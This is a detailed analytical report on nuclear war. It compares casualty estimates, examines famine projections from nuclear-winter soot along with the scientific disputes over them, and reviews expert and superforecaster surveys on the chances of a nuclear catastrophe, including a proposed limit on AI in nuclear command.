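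| Office of Technology Assessment | Attacks on military and economic targets | A large part of the 1979 arsenals | 70–160 million American, about 50–105 million Soviet | — |
| Glaser | US–Russian war that ends with attacks on cities | 300–600 on cities, plus earlier strikes | 34 million | 57 million |
| Rethink Priorities | US–Russian exchange, averaged over scenarios | Varies | 51 million | — |

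The 1979 figures for the United States and Russia are much higher than the modern ones, partly because the arsenals were larger then and the calculations included fallout. The Princeton total is best read as a low estimate for the war it describes, because it omits fallout and later deaths from lack of medical care. The India–Pakistan totals are high because the cities are dense and Toon and colleagues assume a mass fire in every one. The famine study by Lili Xia and co-authors uses direct death tolls from 27 million to 360 million, which covers most of these results.

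### What moves the total

The death toll depends most on whether attacks target cities or military sites. In the Princeton simulation, the attacks on cities last 45 minutes and cause 85.3 million of the 91.5 million casualties. The Office of Technology Assessment found that deliberately targeting people would add 20 to 30 million deaths on each side, even in a very large war.

But a nuclear attack can kill millions even when it doesn't target people. The same agency examined a hypothetical Soviet attack on American oil refineries with only 10 missiles, each carrying 10 warheads. It estimated that about five million Americans would die, because so many live near refineries. A similar American attack would kill about one million Soviet citizens, since Soviet refineries were farther from housing and many of the American warheads were smaller.

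Warning could save many people, though it is hard to say how many. American officials concluded from opinion surveys that about 10% of the population would leave home for somewhere safer in a severe crisis, even without an order. A conventional war over Taiwan might give people weeks to leave, but a false alarm or a sudden attempt to disarm the enemy, both dangers AI could worsen, might give them only minutes. Ordering everyone out of the cities is also dangerous, because the other side might take it as preparation for an attack.

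Shelter helps most against fallout. In the refinery attack, American deaths fell by a third when the weapons were ground bursts and people went to the best fallout shelter within two miles of home. In attacks on nuclear forces, good shelter could save many more people, but more than a million would die in either country even in the best case. People also need food, water and medicine in the shelter, and somewhere safe to go when they leave. Ordinary buildings give much less protection near the explosion, where they can collapse or burn.

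Many weapons would never explode over their targets because some would fail, the enemy would destroy others, and governments would hold some back. Toon and colleagues assume that 15% of the long-range weapons fail and that India keeps 100 warheads in reserve to deter China.

Losing part of a large arsenal reduces deaths by a smaller proportion, because attackers hit the most crowded targets first or aim several warheads at each target. According to Burr, the 1961 American estimates were 80 million Soviet casualties if only the bombers and missiles on alert took part, and 108 million if the full force did.

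An attack that destroyed 95 of 100 Chinese launchers would still leave five. If each of those delivered one 250-kiloton warhead to a large American city, the averages from the 2006 study imply between 750,000 and 1.5 million deaths.

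## Deaths from famine after a nuclear war

In 2022 Lili Xia and co-authors estimated in *Nature Food* how many people would starve after a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities cooled the climate. Their estimates range from 255 million after a small war between India and Pakistan to 5.3 billion after a war between the United States and Russia.

These figures depend heavily on two assumptions. Xia and co-authors assume that huge amounts of soot would reach the stratosphere and that international trade in food would stop completely. Scientists at an American weapons laboratory dispute the assumption about soot.

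### From soot to hunger

Soot, the black part of smoke, absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which then rises and carries the soot higher. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, has almost no rain, so soot there can spread around the globe and stay for years. Mills and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, calculated that the amount of soot in the stratosphere would take 8.7 years to fall to 37% of its starting value, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier studies. At their rate, nearly a third of the soot would remain after a decade.

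Xia and co-authors ran a climate model with six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 Tg. They assumed a war in mid-May and simulated the climate for 15 years. They then fed the resulting sunlight, temperature and rainfall into a crop model covering maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and the ocean changes into a model of ocean fishing.

In the climate model, farmland cools by up to 1.5°C after 5 Tg of soot and by up to 14.8°C after 150 Tg. During the last ice age, the global average temperature was about 5°C lower than it is now. The cold is worst in the first year or two and lasts more than a decade.

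With 5 Tg of soot, the four crops provide 7% fewer calories on average over the first five years, a larger shortfall than any since United Nations records began in 1961. With 47 Tg the loss reaches 50%, and with 150 Tg it reaches about 90% in the third and fourth years. Fish could not fill the gap, because wild sea fish provide only about 0.5% of the calories people eat, and catches would fall too.

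Northern countries lose the most food because their growing seasons are already short. In the second year after a war that puts 47 Tg of soot into the atmosphere, China has 82% less food and the United States 79% less, while India has only 18% less. If that war were between India and Pakistan, most of the people who starved would live in other countries.

Xia and co-authors estimate deaths from harvests in the second year, when they assume that people have eaten all stored food. They also assume that countries don't trade food and that people eat half of the grain now fed to animals, leaving the other half for the animals. In their calculation, each country gives as many people as it can 1,911 calories a day, enough for an underweight person to keep working. (Average intake in 2010 was about 2,310.) Everyone else gets no food and is counted as starving to death.

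Assuming that some people get no food gives a lower death toll than assuming that everyone gets an equal share. If a country had enough food for half its people and divided it equally, each person would get about 955 calories a day. That is less than a resting body needs, so nearly everyone would eventually die.

| Soot | Explosions on urban targets | Yield of each | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the second year |
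|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 | 15 kt | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 | 15 kt | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 | 50 kt | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 | 100 kt | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 | 100 kt | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 | 100 kt | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

All but the last row describe wars between India and Pakistan. The 47 Tg war needs 500 warheads, although the two countries had only about 330 between them in 2024. Xia and co-authors call the 150 Tg case a war between the United States and Russia, but it also includes strikes on China, Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. If people in that case also ate all the food that households now throw away, the number without food would fall only to 5.1 billion.

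The last column uses 2010 populations, which totaled 6.7 billion in the countries studied. The 5.3 billion in the bottom row is therefore about 80% of the people in those countries. The same share of today's world population of 8.3 billion would be about 6.6 billion, though this adjustment is approximate because farmers now grow more food than they did in 2010.

### Adding direct deaths and famine deaths

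The last two columns of the table should not be added together, because Xia and co-authors did not subtract the people killed in the explosions before they worked out who would have food. Someone who died in Chicago on the first day could appear in both columns.

In the 150 Tg war, nearly all the direct deaths are double-counted in this way. The United States, Russia and China each lose about 99% of their food, so almost all their people are already counted among the famine deaths. The combined toll is therefore about 5.3 or 5.4 billion, rather than the 5.7 billion from simple addition.

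The overlap is much smaller when only India and Pakistan fight. Harvests in those two countries stay fairly high in the model, so most of the people the weapons kill would otherwise have had food. Adding the columns for the 47 Tg war gives just under 2.7 billion deaths, which is probably only a little too high.

Both totals leave out people who starve because the war has destroyed local roads, ports and fuel supplies. Xia and co-authors say that in the countries that fought, such problems would probably matter more than the climate. In India and Pakistan, they could add many millions of deaths.

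### How much depends on trade

Some countries cannot feed themselves even in a normal year. Xia and co-authors calculate that if trade had stopped in 2010, with no war and no soot, countries could have fed only 94.8% of their people. The other 5.2% is about 350 million people, more than the 255 million who go without food in the smallest war, which produces 5 Tg of soot. The war figure is lower because in that scenario people eat half of the grain otherwise fed to animals. The famine estimate for the smallest war therefore depends more on the end of trade than on the cold.

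The study's global averages allow an estimate of how many people would go hungry if countries shared all their food. After the 47 Tg war, the world would have 37% less to eat than in 2010, or about 1,460 calories a day per person. Divided into portions of 1,911 calories, that would feed 77% of people and leave 1.6 billion with nothing, compared with 2.5 billion without sharing. The table repeats this calculation for the other wars, and then assumes that households, which waste about a fifth of their food, also stop doing so.

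| Soot | No trade (Xia and co-authors) | Same food, shared worldwide | Shared worldwide, with no household waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 255 million | None | None |
| 16 Tg | 926 million | None | None |
| 27 Tg | 1.4 billion | Almost none | None |
| 37 Tg | 2.1 billion | 0.9 billion | None |
| 47 Tg | 2.5 billion | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| 150 Tg | 5.3 billion | 4.8 billion | 4.4 billion |

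Xia and co-authors find that even after the 47 Tg war, there would be enough food for everyone if people also ate all of the grain that now goes to animals. The number of people who starve could therefore range from zero to 2.5 billion, even with the same soot and harvests.

Trade matters much less in the 150 Tg war, because the world has food for only about 28% of its people. Moving that food between countries would save roughly half a billion lives, but more than four billion people would still have nothing to eat.

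Perfect sharing is unrealistic, since more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020 although the world grew more than enough food for everyone. A complete end to trade is also unlikely to last. In the model, Australia's wheat does fairly well even after 150 Tg of soot, and Australia would still want fuel, medicines and spare parts from abroad. But countries with the least to sell would struggle to buy anything, and many of them already depend on imported grain.

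### Whether the soot would rise high enough

None of this happens unless cities burn fiercely enough. In their 2025 review of the evidence, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine use a simple formula for the amount of soot:

soot = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of the fuel that burns × share of burned fuel that becomes soot.

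If 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons each burn 13 square kilometres, consuming all the fuel there and turning 2% of it into soot, the total amount of soot depends on how much fuel those areas contain.

| Fuel per square metre of ground | A place with about that much | Soot from 100 fires |
|---|---|---|
| 15 kg | An average American city | 0.4 Tg |
| 40 kg | Hiroshima in 1945 | 1.0 Tg |
| 190 kg | Hamburg in 1943, on a high estimate | 4.9 Tg |

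Only the last row comes close to the 5 Tg of soot in the smallest of the wars above. The share that becomes soot is also uncertain. The 1983 study that introduced the idea of nuclear winter used figures for urban fires that imply a share of about 1%, which would halve every result in the table.

Toon and colleagues, who produced the soot estimates for India and Pakistan, assumed in 2007 that cities contain about 11 tonnes of fuel per person. At that rate, a district would need about 17,000 people per square kilometre to reach 190 kilograms of fuel per square metre. Parts of many South Asian cities are more crowded than that. But a survey of homes in Kanpur, in northern India, found only about 30 kilograms of fuel per square metre of floor. If four-storey homes of this kind covered half the ground, they would hold 60 kilograms per square metre of ground. Warehouses and shops can hold much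 more, but 5 Tg of soot still looks like a high estimate for 100 small weapons.

Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, simulated the same war in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). They modelled the explosion, the spread of the fire and then the world's climate. They found small, short-lived changes in temperature, mostly around the Arctic, and no nuclear winter. According to Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019), the simulated fires released about 4 million tonnes of carbon. That is nearly as much as the 5 million tonnes in the earlier studies, but most of it did not stay in the air.

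The type of fire affects how high the smoke rises. A firestorm sends up a powerful central column of smoke, while a fire that moves with the wind usually produces a weaker one. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, attributes the disagreement to this difference and to how each group estimates the soot.

Alan Robock and colleagues, who had produced many of the earlier climate estimates, objected in 2019 that the fire in the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel to represent a crowded Asian city. Reisner and colleagues (2019), in *Reply to comment by Robock et al*, reran the simulation with more than 700 kilograms of fuel per square metre, several times as much as in wartime Hamburg. This time they got a firestorm, but still very little soot in the stratosphere.

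The simulation covered only a few hours, which weakens that reply. The National Academies point out that sunlight can keep warming smoke that has stopped rising below the stratosphere and may lift it there later. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose this way and stayed in the stratosphere for months, but those fires put at most about 0.02 Tg of soot there, 250 times less than the smallest war in the famine study.

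A later simulation from Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, lies between the two positions. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) modelled how smoke would rise from individual fires and used the results in a climate model. According to ZME Science's summary, the world would cool by 1 to 1.5°C if the weapons burned dense city districts, and hardly at all if they burned suburbs. Wagman and colleagues assumed that all 100 explosions would start large fires like the one in Hiroshima, so they did not test whether such fires would form.

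The dispute therefore seems to be mostly about fuel and fire, and much less about what soot would do in the stratosphere. According to the National Academies, a firestorm usually needs at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre. American cities average 14 to 21, though their centres have more. Yet most climate studies assume that every explosion causes a firestorm. Some surely would not, so the soot figures in the famine study are probably too high for the wars it describes.

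In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) notes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have doubted it. He argues that the laboratories have an interest in the outcome, because a first strike makes less sense if its smoke would also starve the attacker. The Livermore results do not fit this pattern very well, since they include substantial cooling. The evidence for severe cooling, however, comes from a small group of researchers who often reuse the same simulations. Robock and Toon also helped write the famine study, so it is not an independent check on their soot estimates.

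### What the National Academies concluded

The US Congress asked for the National Academies' review in 2021, and the committee published it in June 2025. The review describes four war scenarios for other researchers to model. The last column below is the number of warheads in or next to urban areas multiplied by their yields.

| War | Warheads exploded | In or next to urban areas | Combined yield in or next to urban areas |
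|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | 2,000 | 400 | 88 megatons |
| United States and China | 400 | 180 | 84 megatons |
| India and Pakistan | 150 | 20 | 0.4 megatons |
| A single demonstration explosion | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The National Academies committee assumed that each country would use about half of its weapons, because some would be in reserve or under maintenance and governments would probably escalate in steps instead of firing everything at once. It also expected most attacks to be on military targets outside cities. It said the true number of warheads could be more than double its figures or less than half of them.

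The committee designed the 400-warhead war as a US–China exchange. It started from roughly half of the 500 warheads China was then thought to have, plus a similar number of American ones. If China used half of its present 620 warheads and the United States responded with the same number, there would be 620 explosions.

The National Academies committee did not estimate the cooling, lost harvests or deaths for any of the nuclear wars it considered. It considered climate models fairly reliable, but thought scientists know much less about how governments would use their weapons, how cities would burn and how societies would respond. Each step depends on the uncertain result of the one before, so the committee judged that nobody can yet give precise figures for the outcome. It recommended that several groups simulate the same wars with different models, as climate scientists already do for global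 warming.

In the 150 Tg war, Xia and co-authors assume that 4,400 warheads explode on urban targets, 11 times as many as explode in or near urban areas in the committee's scenario for a war between the United States and Russia. If the committee's scenario is more realistic, five billion famine deaths would be close to a worst case for a general nuclear war.

A US–China nuclear war would not necessarily cause a small famine, even though China's arsenal is small. The committee's US–China scenario involves only a fifth as many warheads as its US–Russia scenario, but almost the same explosive power in or near urban areas. This is because the urban warheads in the US–China scenario are larger on average and make up 45% of the total, compared with 20% in the US–Russia scenario.

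In the wars that Xia and co-authors model with 100-kiloton weapons, each megaton on urban targets produces between about 0.3 and 1.5 Tg of soot. The rate is lowest in the largest war, in which many weapons hit places with less to burn. At those rates, a very rough estimate is that the committee's US–China war would produce between 30 and 130 Tg. If trade stopped, that much soot would leave at least 1.4 billion people without food.

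There are good reasons to think this range is too high. In the US–China scenario, 150 of the 180 urban warheads explode at or near the ground, where they would start smaller fires than higher up. Some would land beside a city instead of in it. The conversion also repeats the assumption that every explosion starts a huge fire. If Reisner and colleagues are right about how little soot reaches the stratosphere, the famine from cooling could be small.

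Limited nuclear use would produce too little soot to change the world's climate, but it could still cause hunger by setting off panic in markets and halting shipping. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could sharply raise food prices far from the explosions. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many people the resulting hunger would kill.

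### Stocks, trade and new foods

The most optimistic published result comes from a 2024 study in which Rivers and colleagues modelled a nuclear winter. They assumed that trade would continue and that the world would adapt quickly and on a large scale. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, reports their conclusion that international cooperation, new technology and food aid could prevent many, and potentially all, of the famine deaths.

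Much of this research comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies "resilient foods" that people could eat if sunlight failed. Seaweed grows fast in cold water, and bacteria in tanks can turn natural gas or hydrogen into protein. Paper mills could make sugar from wood, and farmers could move hardy crops to places that are now too warm for them. Jehn, who wrote his review with ALLFED's help, finds nothing in physics or current technology that would stop humanity from growing enough food. He thinks distribution, trade and coordination are harder problems.

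This is good evidence that mass starvation would not be inevitable, but it does not show that survival would be likely. Building thousands of tanks or seaweed farms takes steel, electricity and shipping, and the war might have destroyed much of the industry that supplies them. A study that Jehn cites found that losing fertilizer, pesticides and other farm supplies could cut production by up to 70%, and part of that loss would add to the losses from cold. If the cold halved a harvest and the lack of supplies then removed 70% of the rest, only 15% would remain.

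Poor countries would have the most trouble because they could not build many of these facilities themselves, and without continued trade and a great deal of aid, their people might never get the food. Jehn also cites a 2025 study that found severe disruption to the food trade even after smaller nuclear wars. Governments have restricted exports in much milder emergencies, including the rice crisis of 2007–08.

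The world's food stocks would last about nine months at normal rates of eating, and Xia and co-authors assume that people would use them up in the first year. If governments stretched them over five years instead, they would provide about 350 extra calories per person a day. In the 37 Tg war, that would just cover the shortage in the second year if all countries shared their food. But governments would have to start strict rationing while warehouses were still full, and persuade countries with large stocks to give some away.

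Recent research has filled some gaps in the famine estimates without settling them. Relocating crops could greatly reduce the losses, according to a 2025 study by Blouin and colleagues. Another 2025 study, by Shi and colleagues, found that the extra ultraviolet light passing through a damaged ozone layer would reduce harvests further only in the most severe wars. In 2026 Lamilla Cuellar and colleagues found that frost would reach deeper into the ground and could disrupt drinking water across large parts of the Northern Hemisphere, a danger the famine study does not consider.

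A more basic problem is that nobody has grown crops under the light expected in a nuclear winter. The crop models rely on plants grown in normal sunlight. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University and ALLFED have begun growth-chamber trials, but Jehn wrote in February 2026 that they were incomplete and would provide only a first data point.

If a war put tens of teragrams of soot into the stratosphere, a famine death toll between hundreds of millions and two or three billion seems more plausible than zero or five billion. There would probably still be some trade and adaptation, but not the worldwide cooperation that the lowest estimates assume. This range is a judgement, not a result from any model, and it does not include the separate uncertainty about whether a given war would produce that much soot.

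The description of Brian Toon's October 2026 lecture at Stanford, *The Science of Nuclear Winter*, gives a higher estimate. According to it, explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and environmental change and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many, which would approach the whole population of the planet. The description also states that no US federal agency has set up the kind of research programme the National Academies recommended.

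The United Nations is preparing its first broad study of the effects of nuclear war since 1988, due in 2027. The General Assembly voted in December 2024 to create an independent panel, which has 21 scientists and covers climate, farming, public health and the world economy, according to the UN disarmament office's web page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The panel consulted governments and outside experts in New York in April 2026 and met in Geneva in September.

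## How likely a nuclear war is, according to forecasters

In 2024 two research groups, the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, asked 110 nuclear experts how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts and 1% among 41 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts about world politics.

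*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results and calls an event of this size a nuclear catastrophe. The threshold excludes limited nuclear use and even some larger wars, such as von Hippel and Lisowski's hypothetical war over Taiwan, with 24 explosions and 2.6 million deaths.

| | People asked | Median | Middle half of the answers |
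|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| American public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

Spread evenly over the years to 2045, a 5% chance is about 0.25% a year and a 1% chance is about 0.05%. The median expert or superforecaster spent nine hours on the survey's two questionnaires.

The experts disagreed with each other even more than the two medians suggest. A quarter of them gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave 18.5% or more. Their average answer must have been at least 6%, the figure if everyone in each quarter of the group had given that quarter's lowest answer. The average matters more than the median for multiplying the probability by a death toll.

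Participants who gave low estimates pointed out that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and that killing 10 million people would probably require attacks on major cities. Those who gave high estimates worried about conflicts involving nuclear powers, new military technology and the decline of arms control.

Williams and colleagues also asked experts how likely each rivalry was to be the main cause if a nuclear catastrophe happened. For China and the United States, the median answer was 15% among the 12 experts who had picked that rivalry as their speciality and 10% among the other 98. Multiplying these figures by the 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe before 2045 gives a chance of roughly 0.5% to 0.75% that a US–China war causes one by then. The experts attributed most of the risk to other rivalries, above all Russia and NATO.

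### Events that would change the forecasts

Participants then estimated the chance of various events before 2030 and said how their forecast of a catastrophe would change if they knew each event would happen. The table shows median answers. In the first, third and fifth rows, "fighting" means conflict that causes more than 500 deaths in one calendar year, counting both soldiers and civilians.

| Event before 2030 | Chance (experts) | Risk multiplied by (experts) | Chance (superforecasters) | Risk multiplied by (superforecasters) |
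|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting between the United States and China | 10% | 1.8 | 6% | 2 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| Fighting between the United States and Russia | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 |
| Deliberate nuclear attack | 1% | 4 | 0.5% | 6.7 |
| Inadvertent nuclear attack | 1.3% | 3 | 0.1% | 3 |
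| Accidental nuclear explosion | 1% | 1 | 0.05% | 1 |

An inadvertent attack is one launched by a government that wrongly believes it is under attack, for example because of a false alarm. An accidental explosion is one that no leader ordered. About 15% of participants would lower their forecast after an accidental explosion, because they thought it might frighten governments into taking more care.

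An expert who started with a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe and applied the median multiplier would raise it to 9% after fighting between the United States and China. A superforecaster who started at 1% would go to 2%. Both groups therefore expected such a war to end without a nuclear catastrophe. But the fighting had to cause only 500 deaths to count. The CSIS base case for a war over Taiwan had about 14,000 deaths in three weeks, and a war of that size would presumably have raised the forecasts more.

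Surprisingly, experts raised their forecasts more for an invasion of Taiwan, which the United States might stay out of, than for direct fighting between the two powers, but the difference probably means little. Only 36 experts gave usable answers to these two questions, the middle half of their multipliers ranged from 1 to about 5 for both events, and the 11 superforecasters who answered gave direct fighting the larger multiplier.

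Williams and colleagues asked participants what they would believe if they knew an event was coming, so the multipliers can reflect what the event would reveal as well as what it would cause. Someone might lower their forecast after an arms control agreement because it showed that relations had improved, even if the agreement itself did nothing. An invasion of Taiwan might raise a forecast partly because it would show that deterrence was failing and that Beijing had become more willing to take risks. Readers therefore cannot work out from the table how much preventing an invasion would cut the risk.

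Williams and colleagues asked participants to imagine that, in 2030, a panel of experts agreed that better tracking had made Chinese, Russian or American missile submarines significantly less reliable for retaliation. The median participant would not change their forecast. Some expected an effect but disagreed about its direction, and a government could panic about its submarines long before a panel agreed that it should. Still, people who study nuclear weapons professionally mostly did not treat this as a major danger, which is a reason to be less confident that AI would be most dangerous if it exposed second-strike forces.

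### A limit on AI in nuclear command

In the second questionnaire, participants judged policies that might reduce the risk. This time Williams and colleagues told them to consider only a policy's effects and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about the state of the world.

One policy concerned AI and applied to the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. They would first agree on a way to assess the risks of using an AI model in the systems that command and control nuclear weapons. The assessment would cover features of the model such as its error rate, transparency, alignment and vulnerability to hacking, along with the importance of its task and how independently it worked. The five would then declare a moratorium on the uses they judged high-risk, but could still use AI for the rest. They would also begin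 discussing AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. All this had to happen before 1 January 2027.

| Policy | Cut in risk (experts) | Cut in risk (superforecasters) | Chance of adoption (experts) | Chance of adoption (superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Reviews by all nuclear-armed states of how they might launch by mistake | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
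| AI risk assessment and moratorium | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| All six general policies together | 50% | 42% | — | — |

(For the chance of adoption, Williams and colleagues gave governments three more years, so the AI policy could take until the start of 2030.)

No participant whose answer they analysed thought the AI policy would increase the risk, and 22% of experts thought it would make no difference. In absolute terms, the median expert expected a reduction of 0.5 percentage points and the median superforecaster 0.04. At first sight these figures look wrong, since 20% of 5% is a whole percentage point and 7% of 1% is 0.07. But the median of each column comes from a different person. Three invented experts show how this can happen:

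| | Forecast without the policy | Cut in risk | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Expert B | 5% | 5% | 0.25 |
| Expert C | 20% | 20% | 4 |
| Median | 5% | 20% | 0.5 |

The average reduction in this example is about 1.6 points, three times the median, because Expert C starts with a much higher forecast. Another, minor reason for the mismatch in the real data is that two experts thought a catastrophe had no chance of happening, so Williams and colleagues could include them in the absolute figures but not the relative ones.

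The AI policy would help with false alarms and bad advice in the five countries. It would not slow the AI race, protect data centres or stop anyone from using AI to hunt for submarines, and it leaves out India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. So the 20% is an estimate for one partial remedy and doesn't measure how much of the total risk comes from AI.

### Other forecasts

Experts have made similar forecasts since the 1980s. Williams and colleagues list several, and the last column below shows each one converted to a constant annual rate.

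| Year | Event | Forecasters | Probability | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 11 experts | 29% | 0.7% |
| 2005 | Nuclear attack within 10 years | 79 experts | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2015 | Nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years | 50 experts | 5–7% | 0.2–0.3% |
| 2022 | Nuclear weapons reduce the human population by at least 10% by 2050 | 12 experts | 3.4% | 0.12% |
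| 2022 | The same | 88 superforecasters | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| 2024 | Nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | 110 experts | 5% | 0.25% |
| 2024 | The same | 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.05% |

The 2022 figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. The experts gave an 8% chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the population by a tenth, or hundreds of millions of people, by 2100, and a 0.55% chance that they would cause extinction by then. The superforecasters gave 4% and 0.074%.

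A tenth of humanity is now about 830 million people, 83 times the 2024 survey's threshold of 10 million deaths. The larger disaster should be less likely, but superforecasters in 2022 gave it a slightly higher annual chance than superforecasters in 2024 gave the smaller one. The 2022 tournament began a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, which may partly explain this. A twofold difference between surveys probably does not mean much.

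*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion with incentives to share their best arguments.

In *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) at the Carnegie Endowment asked forecasters and nuclear experts about specific crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths, rather than about the whole world over 20 years. Thirty-six people took part in three workshops, one each on China, Russia and North Korea. They estimated the chance that a crisis would climb from each of six thresholds to the next. The lower thresholds included another 100 deaths and an adversary putting its nuclear forces on alert, and the highest was a nuclear attack on an American state. Participants could also add paths that skipped a threshold.

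Kwong and colleagues found "an extraordinary level of uncertainty", which they attribute mainly to real disagreement about how wars escalate. Breaking a forecast into steps can make such disagreement very visible. If one person gives each of six steps a 50% chance and another gives each 20%, their overall estimates are 1.6% and 0.006%, which differ by a factor of more than 200.

Participants in the China workshop thought a conflict would be especially dangerous if it threatened the Communist Party's hold on power, as losing a war over Taiwan might. They generally thought the most likely first use of a nuclear weapon would be a demonstration explosion, and that the United States would probably not respond with a nuclear weapon. That outcome would count as limited nuclear use, far short of a catastrophe as defined in the 2024 survey.

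### What has changed since 2024

Alexander Sorg presented a later article on the 2024 survey in October 2025, and Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025) gives its abstract. The medians are still 5% and 1%, so the article reports the same forecasts as before.

Two prominent assessments from 2026 rate the danger without giving a probability. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in *November 2026* (2026), shows its Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, but nobody can convert seconds into a percentage. *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) reports that a commission of 37 experts convened by *The Lancet* put those two dangers at the top of 17 threats to health up to 2100. The 2024 survey therefore still seems to be the best source of numbers, although several of the situations it covered have since changed.

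- India and Pakistan fought in May 2025. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, calls it the first large-scale combat with aircraft, missiles and drones between nuclear-armed states. Published death tolls were well below 500, so it does not appear to have met the survey's definition.
- New START expired in February 2026. The 25 experts who answered a question on a successor treaty thought it would cut the risk by 20% and had a 20% chance of happening. Participants knew the expiry date, so their forecasts may already have allowed for it.
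- The talks agreed in Shenzhen could develop into something like the regular, high-level US–China nuclear dialogue that ten experts judged. Their medians were a 25% cut in risk and a 45% chance of adoption.
- The 2026 understandings between Trump and Xi on crisis communications and military AI fall short of the survey's policies, which required all nuclear-armed states to join the network and five of them to ban specific uses of AI.

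China has not yet invaded Taiwan. If the risk was spread evenly between spring 2024 and the end of 2029, the experts' 25% leaves about a 14% chance for the next three years, and the superforecasters' 19% leaves about 11%. That assumption may be wrong, because China's forces are growing and some experts may have expected the danger to come late in the period.

The largest change since the survey may be in AI. Participants answered when the best models were far weaker than they are now, and they were not asked what would happen if one country gained a large lead in AI. Each participant's 5% or 1% includes whatever they assumed about such a lead, which for many was probably very little. If AI has made a US–China war more likely since then, the forecasts do not reflect it.

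### How far to trust the numbers

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions resolved within one to six months. Nobody has shown that superforecasters are also good at forecasting rare disasters 20 years ahead, and waiting will not settle the matter. The experts' median forecast gave a 95% chance of no nuclear catastrophe by 2045, and the superforecasters' gave 99%. If none occurs, someone who began by thinking the two forecasts equally likely to be right would favour the superforecasters by only 51 to 49.

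The absence of a nuclear attack in the 81 years since 1945 is some evidence against the highest forecasts. If the annual chance of an attack had been 2.2%, as the 2005 survey implies, the chance of going that long without one would have been only about one in six. With an annual chance of 0.25%, it would have been about four in five. But the record cannot show whether the true annual chance is 0.25% or 0.05%. It is also hard to know how much of the record was luck. Bunn cites President Kennedy's guess that the Cuban missile crisis had a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war.

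Forecasts for a short period have the same problem. Professional forecasters for Metaculus put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%, according to Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*. No such war began, but that was the likely outcome whether the true chance was 0.35%, 3% or almost zero. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying within a month from a Russian nuclear explosion over London. Kwong and colleagues report that their answers ranged from one in 5,000 to one in 20 billion.

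Conditional forecasts often cannot be scored because the condition is never met. In autumn 2022, American intelligence reportedly estimated a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if his army faced a disaster in Ukraine. Kwong and colleagues describe the disaster as Russian troops being surrounded in Kherson, and Bunn describes it as a threat to Crimea. The Russians withdrew from Kherson, and Ukraine never got close to retaking Crimea. Although the estimate could not be scored, it apparently led Washington to begin a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow.

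Forecasts without a track record can still be checked for consistency. If an invasion of Taiwan has a 25% chance and multiplies the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2.3, then about 57% of the catastrophes that experts expect would follow an invasion. Yet experts typically gave only a 10% to 15% chance that a US–China war would be the main cause. Some of the gap could come from using medians of different groups, and some from participants who thought an invasion would be a sign of wider trouble. Anyone who combines numbers from the survey should expect errors of this size.

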